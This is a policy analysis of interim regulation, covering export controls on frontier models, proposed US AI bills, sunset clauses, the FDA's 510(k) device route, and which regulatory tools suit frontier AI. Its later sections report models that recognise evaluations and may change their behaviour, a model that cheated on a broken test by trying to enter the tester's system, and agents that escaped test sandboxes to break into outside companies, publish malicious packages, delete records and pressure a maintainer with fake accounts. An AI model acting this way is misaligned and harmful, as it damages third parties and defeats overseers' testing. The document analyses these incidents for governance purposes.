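The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it privately inform a company that it needs a licence if an item could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department regularly sends similar "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers. Just Security considers the method familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

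Mayer Brown identifies several weaknesses in the department's position. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item. Anthropic's customers sent the model requests over the internet and received its answers, not the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person.

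Another objection is procedural. Before the department identifies an emerging technology under the 2018 Act, it must conduct an interagency review and give public notice. The four House members asked whether it had done so. Kessler testified that no interagency review took place and that is-informed letters do not require one.

The government has some grounds for defending the directive. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, and courts are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. A private letter can also take effect within a day, which is valuable if the danger is real. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the directive. The department has since eased the restriction, so the court might decide that too little is left to rule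 on, which would leave the next developer facing the same uncertainty.

Mayer Brown suggests a more regular method, in which the department could write a technical description of the models it worries about and place them in an existing holding category for items without a permanent classification. Every developer would then know the threshold and be subject to the control.

### Who gains from a secret rulebook

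Smaller developers complain that they are competing against companies that have read the rules, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Large developers can plan their testing and launches around the framework, while a start-up may discover only late in development that its model is covered. Firms that have not seen the terms may also decline to take part, which would defeat the framework's purpose.

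Trusted partners also gain an advantage, because a security company with early access to a powerful model can find flaws and improve its products before its competitors can. The order does not specify how officials should choose these partners, and one law firm soon advised clients to approach the agencies early. Just Security argues that leading developers may welcome a system that relies on officials' discretion if they are confident of having access to those officials.

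The burden of review has so far fallen on the leading developers. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for weeks, and OpenAI had to postpone a launch. As incumbents, they benefit more from information and influence than from lighter treatment.

Developers of open-weight models were largely left out of the preview of the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), but they also escape the review. For safety, open models need the review more, because a company can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, but not an open one. Their exclusion may reflect the limits of a voluntary scheme. The scheme works because American companies want to stay on good terms with the government, a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, have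 no such reason to cooperate.

### What Congress might put in its place

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, an earlier draft would have set aside many state AI laws. For that reason Bullock (2026), writing that summer in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it harmful overall, though the best federal proposal so far.

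| Proposal | Status | Main control on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July, since revised | Evaluation and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

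The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as a separate bill seven weeks after that draft appeared (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The parent draft would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and have it license private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. A developer that failed to report a hazard found in an audit would face a penalty of $1 million per violation (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

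Supporters think private auditors can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argues in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that legislators should not try to write perfect rules and then freeze them. The trade group NetChoice objects that audits could expose trade secrets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether to build a new industry of assessors when there are only about five frontier developers, since government testers might be faster and more independent. The strength of a compulsory review would also depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. If the agency could not test every model in time, it would have to delay releases or allow them without testing.

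The MONITOR Act is the most direct replacement for the present arrangement. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It would require approval before release, so officials could attach conditions, limit the first users or widen access in stages. But an understaffed regulator could also delay every new model, including harmless ones.

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a draft about two weeks later. The bill would place evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Liability is useful while nobody has agreed on a pass mark for models, because it doesn't require one. But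 most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so something else would have to govern models released before then.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and only if the model threatened about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A definite threshold does protect companies from arbitrary orders. The draft's effect depends largely on whether officials would have to prove that harm of that size was likely or only that it was possible, because pre-release tests can rarely prove that it is likely.

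The bills will also need to settle how long a block lasts and who can overturn it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. It regards the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, another bill introduced in the summer, as early attempts at parts of this. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for much technology law, also said in October that he backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

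Appeals against a decision to block a release are harder to design for AI than for most products. If the company could release the model while a court considered the case, the ruling would come too late to matter, especially if the weights were open. If the block stayed in force for a year, the model would be obsolete by the time the company won. California's rule for driverless cars keeps a suspension in force but gives the company an early hearing. A similar rule for AI would limit both problems, provided the judges or officials at the hearing could see the classified evidence.

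The White House has gone ahead without waiting for a law. In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

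## How provisional measures end, or fail to end

A provisional measure can expire on a fixed date, be replaced by a standard or a permanent rule, or be withdrawn by a regulator after bad results. It can also become permanent because nobody gets round to ending it.

| Ending | Example | If nobody acts, the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Japan's conditional approval of HeartSheet | Ends |
| Replacement | The FAA's drone exemptions, which gave way to Part 107 | Continues |
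| Withdrawal | The FDA's emergency authorization of hydroxychloroquine | Continues |
| Quiet permanence | High-risk medical devices that the FDA cleared without full review | Continues |

A provisional measure ends without anyone acting only if it has a fixed end date. Otherwise, someone must finish the standard that replaces it, or withdraw it on evidence that it has failed, which may never emerge if nobody is required to collect it.

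### Expiry dates, experiments and planned reviews

Lawmakers set a fixed end date with a sunset clause, which ends a law, a rule or even a whole agency unless they renew it. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) distinguishes unconditional clauses, which usually name a date, from conditional ones, which are more complex. The AI Act's rule for repealing its common specifications resembles a conditional clause.

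Texas applies sunset clauses to its state agencies. When an agency comes up for review, it evaluates itself, and then the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission separately study its performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that legislators keep, reform or abolish the agency. If legislators do nothing, the agency closes. The commission reviewed 13 state bodies in the 2024–25 cycle, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

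A sunset clause sets an end date for a rule, but lawmakers may reach that date without knowing whether the rule worked. Experimental legislation is meant to provide that evidence. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) defines an experimental legal regime as a temporary measure, limited to certain places or subjects, that tests a new policy or legal solution. Lawmakers could, for example, let drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 kilometres per hour at weekends on a few motorways, then compare traffic and air quality there with conditions on motorways that kept the usual limit.

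By 2018, more than 50 Dutch laws allowed regulators to run such experiments. Under Dutch drafting guidelines, each law should state the experiment's purpose, its duration and the rules it sets aside. French legislators must also define in advance how they will evaluate an experiment, and after the evaluation they must keep, change or abandon the measure.

These requirements have not always produced good experiments. In 2019 France's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, studied two decades of experiments and found that most had flaws, such as contradictory objectives or badly chosen samples. Some authorities extended measures before anyone had evaluated them, and others used experiments to support decisions they had already made.

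Planned adaptation applies the same idea to rules with no end date. Lawmakers commit in advance to reconsidering a rule, and somebody gathers new evidence for that review, usually with dedicated funding. A review without new evidence may only reflect a change in politics, and an agency can study its rules for years and leave them as they are if there is no commitment to reconsider them.

### Five programmes out of 32

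In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for examples of planned adaptation in US regulation, mostly of health, safety and the environment. They started with reports that agencies had filed after President George H. W. Bush gave them 90 days in 1992 to review all their existing rules, and they asked lawyers and officials for more examples. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, five qualified as planned adaptation.

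More than half of the plans failed at the first step, either because McCray and colleagues could not confirm that the agency had carried out the plan or because the plan affected only minor requirements. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies had changed their rules without collecting new evidence, while others had collected evidence but changed nothing. NHTSA, for example, had published a series of studies of its past safety rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

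| Programme that qualified | Who assesses the evidence | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scientists, checked by outside specialists | A five-year cycle set by Congress |
| Aviation safety | National Transportation Safety Board | Accidents and near misses |
| Drug safety after approval | FDA | Reports of harm |
| Human nutrition | National Academy of Sciences | Once about every five years, later when sponsors paid |
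| Animal nutrition | National Academy of Sciences | When sponsors pay |

According to McCray and colleagues, all five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. The Safety Board, for instance, excludes FAA staff when it decides the probable cause of an air accident. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after a controversy over DC-10 cargo doors that had failed in flight. The board has since made well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible bodies have carried out more than 80% of them.

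McCray and colleagues also found that outsiders, often Congress, had imposed planned adaptation on the agencies. Agencies had understandable reasons not to volunteer, since a rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, a reversal can look like weakness, and reviewing old rules uses money that officials need for new ones.

EPA's limits on particles in the air are the best developed example. Congress ordered a review every five years and increased the research budget to fund a ten-year programme supporting those reviews. The first limits covered all suspended particles. When studies linked smaller particles more closely to illness, EPA set limits for those under 10 micrometres and later for those under 2.5. Clean Air Act rules produced about three-quarters of the estimated benefits of all US regulation, and by one calculation reducing particles accounted for 90% of those benefits, or roughly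 two-thirds of the total. Even so, EPA missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

The survey describes what the five programmes shared, but not how often the rejected ones had the same features, so it cannot establish which features made the difference. The FDA is also a weak example, because busy doctors had little reason to report side effects and stronger reviews were still only a proposal in 2006. The nutrition programme is better evidence that funding matters, because it allows a comparison over time. Experts updated the human guidelines about every five years while the National Institutes of Health paid the core costs. That funding ended in 1995, and the organisers have since had to find sponsors for each review. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies to sponsor it.

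IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a later conference that considered the idea for newer technologies: autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### A temporary route for medical devices

In 1976 Congress created a short route to market for medical devices, and some of the riskiest devices could still use it until 2019. The Medical Device Amendments sorted devices into three classes, with the riskiest, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, in Class III. Congress meant all Class III devices to go through premarket approval, in which the manufacturer supplies evidence, typically from patients, that the device is safe and effective.

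The FDA could not review every device already on sale at once. Congress therefore let manufacturers keep selling the types of class III device that existed before the law, and introduce similar ones, until the FDA issued a regulation requiring full approval for each type. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer only had to show that its new device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) calls this route "a short-term expedient".

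To clear a device under 510(k), the FDA checks that it has the same intended use as an older device. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one and raises no different questions of safety. Most applications contain no clinical data. Each cleared device can then serve as the comparison for the next, so a manufacturer in 2008 could compare its product with the 20th version of a device from before 1976. Nobody had systematically tested the original devices for safety or effectiveness.

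By the late 1980s the FDA had still not required full approval for many device types. In 1990 Congress told it to decide by 1 December 1995 whether to move each one to a lower class or keep it in class III, and then to set a schedule for requiring full approval of those it kept. The FDA announced a strategy for 117 types in 1994 but set no completion dates. By October 2008 it had moved 45 of them to a lower class and required full approval for 53. The other 19 could still use the short route, according to *Medical Devices* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

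In fiscal years 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through 510(k), covering 24 types of device. About two-thirds were for devices that are implanted, sustain life or pose a significant risk. GAO found that 39 of the clearances were for types that the FDA had identified in 1994 as an unreasonably high risk to public health. Twenty of those were for metal-on-metal hip joints. In August 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled a metal-on-metal hip that the FDA had cleared through 510(k), because too many patients needed a second operation.

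The short route saved both the FDA and manufacturers money. The FDA estimated that in 2005 it spent about $18,200 on reviewing a 510(k) submission and $870,000 on a full application. In 2009 it charged manufacturers a standard fee of $3,693 for a 510(k) and $200,725 for a full application. If all 342 class III submissions in the audit had been full applications, the FDA's reviews would have cost about $298 million instead of $6 million. That overstates the saving, because the FDA would have moved some device types to a lower class and manufacturers would have dropped some products. Still, the difference helps explain why a deadline with no penalty had so little effect.

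In 2011 the Institute of Medicine counted 25 device types that were still eligible and urged the FDA to finish its work on them. It also recommended replacing 510(k) for moderate-risk (class II) devices, because similarity to an older product does not show that a device is safe. The Institute did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and it thought that long use in hospitals gave some confidence in the older devices. But after 35 years of the temporary route, the FDA had collected too little information after sale for anyone to be sure the devices were safe or to judge the route itself.

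The FDA finished its work on the last class III device type in December 2019, 43 years after the original law, 24 years after the 1995 deadline that Congress had set in 1990, and more than four years after the agency's own target date. GAO then closed its recommendation. The FDA's work closed the short route only to class III devices, so it did not carry out the institute's recommendation for class II.

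Some of the delay probably did little harm. By 2008 the FDA had settled 98 of the device types in the 1994 strategy, and it moved nearly half of those to a lower class. Full review of every device would have been expensive and partly unnecessary.

### The argument over automatic expiry

Supporters of automatic expiry argue that it forces officials to make a decision they would otherwise put off. Whoever wants to keep a measure must justify it again, and so has a reason to collect evidence beforehand. McCray and colleagues similarly argue that few people will pay to study a question if they think the government has settled it for good. An end date can also win votes, because opponents know that the old rules will return. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) accepts that temporary laws have a political "dark side" but thinks they should be the normal choice in certain well-specified fields.

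American states have tested sunset laws since 1976, when Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive ones. Ryan Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute, summarises a study of about 60 years of state data. The study associates sunset laws with a rise of about 27% in economic output per person within ten years, which is implausibly large for laws that require reviews of agencies. The estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states, and for some groups of states it is negative.

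The gains tapered off about five years after a state adopted its sunset law. Quandt suggests that the first reviews removed the weakest agencies while the others learned to survive. Several states later repealed their laws or replaced them with audits. A Mercatus Center table lists 33 states with some form of sunset review in 2010, including Florida, which abolished its law the following year.

Critics object that renewal becomes routine, as it did in the EU for the Duchenne drug Translarna. An April 2025 order by President Trump tells agencies to put expiry dates on many energy regulations. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that an agency can extend a rule as often as it considers appropriate, by up to five years each time, after inviting comments on the costs and benefits.

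A second objection is that a rule people still need may expire because officials run out of time. Resources' *If/Then* warns that agencies could face legal and practical challenges if they let energy rules lapse under the order without careful analysis.

How serious these objections are depends on whether the expiring measure is a permission or a restriction. When a permission is about to expire, the company that holds it has to act, as Terumo did with HeartSheet. When a restriction is about to expire, such as a safety rule with a sunset clause, the companies under it can gain by withholding what they know, and the regulator has to find evidence that those companies may hold.

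One response is to strengthen the review that comes before the end date. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* considers such reviews central to whether sunset clauses in emergency laws work. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within, regularly check the costs and benefits of major rules, starting with a pilot study.

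### Drafting features that help a measure end

A provisional measure should name its successor, the body that must write it, the deadline, and what happens if that body misses the deadline. Naming the successor was not enough in the 510(k) case, where the 1976 law had already identified premarket approval as the successor.

The review needs its own money for as long as the measure lasts, as the nutrition programme found when it lost its core funding. Someone other than the regulator should assess the evidence, and the drafters should decide beforehand which results would end the measure.

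If the deadline passes without a decision, the default should disadvantage whoever can supply the missing evidence. This usually means that a permission expires, while a restriction stays in force until the companies under it show that it is unnecessary. If a company has supplied its evidence on time and the regulator is late, the company should keep its permission until the regulator decides. American administrative law already does this for many federal licences when the holder applies for renewal in time.

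Renewal should require a new decision with published reasons. Quandt recommends a vote by legislators and no automatic extensions. A regulator could narrow the permission at each renewal, for example by admitting fewer new users, so that a company gains less from collecting its data slowly. Companies should not be able to use one temporary permission as the basis for another. They could do this under 510(k), and each clearance made the route harder to close.

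With these features, the 1976 law might have given manufacturers of existing class III devices five years to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness. Devices whose makers did so would have stayed on sale until the FDA decided. From the sixth year, new devices would have needed full approval, regardless of how much of its own work the FDA had finished. To keep useful new devices from waiting years for review, Congress would have had to pay for many more reviewers or move the less risky types out of class III first.

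## Which tools would work for frontier AI

An interim tool with a firm end date and a well-funded review can still fail if it does not suit the product. The case for governing frontier models the way regulators govern drones, gene therapies or driverless taxis depends on five assumptions.

1. Testers can measure the dangerous capability well enough to decide which models need permission.
2. The regulator can limit how many people a model could harm while evidence is still coming in.
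3. Use of the model supplies the missing evidence.
4. The regulator can withdraw the permission and so stop the harm.
5. An authority has the legal power and the staff to decide in time.

The fourth premise does not hold for gene therapies, because doctors cannot undo an infusion. For frontier models, whether the premises hold depends on the capability and on how the developer releases the model.

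### Measuring the capability

Cybersecurity offers the best chance of a usable measurement. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that whether a software flaw exists and whether a model exploits it are both yes-or-no questions. Experts disagree much more about how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Testers can also compare two models without an agreed standard. Suppose they take 50 programs, each with one serious flaw that nobody has published. The old model finds 5 flaws and the new one finds 30. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 22% for the old model and from 45% to 74% for the new one. Fifty programs are therefore enough to show that the new model is much better at finding these flaws, but not to predict how much damage a criminal could do with it.

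A harder problem is that models often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide what it can do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test how a model chooses to behave, not what it can do.

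A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity to try to measure how often it acted on this suspicion. The suspicion appeared to influence something the model did in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, an omission Cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that estimate, a regulator cannot correct the audit results for the effect.

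Some developers find less awareness of being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, on attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. But the report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The methods for measuring awareness are also unsettled. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts chosen because they worked well on one model could perform almost at chance on another.

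Models can also cheat on tests, which inflates their scores. AISI describes a cyber test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system.

These problems affect low scores more than high ones, provided that testers check each success. Finding 30 real flaws shows that a model can find flaws, whether or not it took the task for a test, but a model that finds none may have held back or received poor instructions. A regulator can therefore use a high score as a reason to require permission but should not accept a low score as proof of safety. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated.

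### Limiting exposure and withdrawing permission

A developer runs a closed model on computers it controls, so it can restrict who has an account, record what users do and switch the model off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. In this respect a closed model is easier to control than a gene therapy or even a fleet of cars.

The control is incomplete because an attacker can steal a user's login or the model's weights. Users also keep what they obtained before their access was withdrawn, such as a list of unrepaired flaws or a working attack program.

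Open-weight models fail both the second and the fourth premise. After the first download of a model, nobody can count or limit its users, and they can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A regulator could still forbid companies from selling services based on the model, but criminals would keep their copies.

### Learning from use

Developers learn from watching how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from such a report how many operations the company missed.

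Past use can also help to forecast a new model's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how a developer can take anonymised conversations with earlier models, have the new model write the next reply and check the replies for misbehaviour. The developer can publish the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. Real conversations also give the model fewer cues that it is being tested. But the method is weakest for new capabilities, because users of an older model would seldom have asked for things it could not do.

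Rare disasters are even harder to learn about. Suppose reviewers check a random million conversations and find no serious attacks. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, which would mean 300 attacks a month on a service with 100 million monthly conversations. Attackers also change their methods once a company starts blocking them, so a good record in one quarter is weaker evidence about the next quarter for attacks than for a drug's side effects.

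### Deciding in time

Few authorities have both the power and the staff to make these decisions. The EU can order a developer to reduce a risk. The United States has relied on agreements and a disputed use of export law, and developers submit models to Britain's AISI voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). As Just Security argues, a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that decides to stop cooperating.

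Most other countries are less prepared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI. The share was also below 30% for incident reporting and for a measure that included governing open-source AI.

### Harm before release

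All the interim permissions discussed so far would apply when a developer wants to release a model. In 2026, however, AI agents that developers were still testing broke into outside organisations' systems.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

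Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August. In each case, an outside partner had built a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is normal for such tests.

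| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
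| Internal research model | It broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task. |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation. For a later assessment, Anthropic restarted the model from points midway through the incident and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

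AISI had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

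Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

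A company can also hold evidence of a break-in for months without noticing it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 session records and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. The company found it while gathering records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further case of similar severity. A regulator that depends on company reports cannot learn of an incident that the company has not noticed.

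Rules for testing, unlike rules for release, might have prevented these incidents. A regulator could require developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, monitor them as they run and limit who may run a model without safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of safety cases for frontier AI, which mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy. The paper points out that aviation engineers build the safety argument from the start of design until the aircraft is retired, and do not rely on the absence of crashes in tests.

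### Does the AI Act cover research?

The EU's response has been slow and legally uncertain. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers in August, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Among other things, it asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, as Constantin reports. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

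Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The developer's duties begin when it first supplies the model in the EU, so on this reading the Act does not apply to a model that escapes during a test.

Other writers disagree, at least partly. Andrš argues that the Act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it publicly. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that the law may not require reports of future incidents. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

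A research exemption makes sense for small experiments, since a university should not need a compliance department to test a prototype. But the harm to Hugging Face from the break-in did not depend on whether OpenAI meant to sell the models involved. The exemption is hardest to defend when the developer later sells the model, because the tests are then part of preparing a commercial product. The strongest case for it is a research model that never leaves the company, although such a model had the largest confirmed role in the OpenAI incident.

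### The debate over drug-style approval

The most ambitious proposal is to regulate frontier models as the FDA regulates drugs. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell, or sometimes even develop, a product until a regulator approves it based on experiments. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug".

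The FDA acquired its powers in stages, as *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. The FDA could not require trials of effectiveness until 1962.

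*Certified Safe* proposes a four-step procedure for AI, modelled mainly on how the FAA certifies types of aircraft.

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a computing threshold applies for permission to begin. It describes its safety and security measures and estimates what the model will be able to do.
2. While the model trains under supervision, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment for each one.
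3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may deploy it and what it must monitor afterwards.

The proposal would be manageable because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and they all follow a similar sequence of steps. It would also cover training and internal use, which rules about release do not cover.

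In a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?*, Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, found four weaknesses in the analogy with drug regulation. A model is harder to define than a drug because its behaviour changes when somebody retrains it or connects it to new tools. Nobody can list all the harms it might cause or say how likely each one is. The harms can spread well beyond the user. Responsibility is also divided among the developer, the companies that build on its model and others.

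Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval could work. They thought regulators could make some of these problems easier by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. That is a reason to use interim tools first, provided they collect evidence.

*Certified Safe* partly solves the problem of defining the product, because the regulator would approve a model only for specified conditions of use. A new tool or purpose outside those conditions would need another decision. The proposal deals less well with unknown harms. The paper says that producing a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments remains an unsolved challenge, and without them a regulator could not justify approving or refusing a model.

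Critics of licensing worry more about who would control AI. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate control in a few companies and governments and undermine open development. A threshold that covered only the largest developers would reduce this danger at first, but as training became cheaper, it would cover more and more small firms unless the regulator raised it.

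The drug model seems too demanding for frontier AI as a whole because developers would have to prove the absence of harms nobody can define. It is more promising for a single measurable ability such as finding software flaws, which Just Security considers the best place to start. Even there, one yes-or-no decision on general release would expose everyone at once, which is the main weakness of conditional approval.

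### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose that shortly before a planned release, a developer discovers that its new closed model found 30 of the 50 hidden flaws in the test described earlier, while its predecessor found five. No standard test exists. Suppose also that the law lets a regulator delay the release, as a bill before the US Senate would.

| Tool | First week | By the third month | After a year | Where it fails |
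|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | Officials repeat the test and try to bypass the safeguards | They recommend better safeguards or a longer delay | They test the next model | Officials cannot hold back a model without a legal power |
| Emergency authorization | Vetted defenders get access while general release waits | Defenders report what they have found and repaired | It ends if public models can do the same work | Attackers may steal a defender's login, and officials may never end the emergency |
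| Staged permit | The regulator publishes the stages and the test for each | A first group of users works under close monitoring | Access widens, or the regulator narrows it again | Early stages may be too small to reveal rare attacks |
| Voluntary code | The developer applies its own risk limits | Outside evaluators check its conclusions | Experts add better tests to the code | The developer chooses the limits |
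| Technical specification | Testers agree on a rough method | A consortium publishes a first version | A standards committee votes on the text | Newer models may have outgrown the test |
| Exemption | The regulator lets one named user depart from the ban on release | It gives similar users the same terms | It turns those terms into a general rule | The best-prepared applicants gain an advantage |
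| Conditional approval | The evidence is too thin to approve anything | General sale begins, with a study to follow | The study is due | Everyone has access before the study is finished |
| Postponed duty | The regulator excuses the developer from a test nobody has written | Other duties continue | The full duty begins if the test exists | It limits nobody's access and collects nothing |

In the first week, the regulator should block general release and give the model to people who can repair important software. An emergency authorization is the best tool for this. Pre-release review can run at the same time, because officials can tell that the new model is much better than the old one without a final score.

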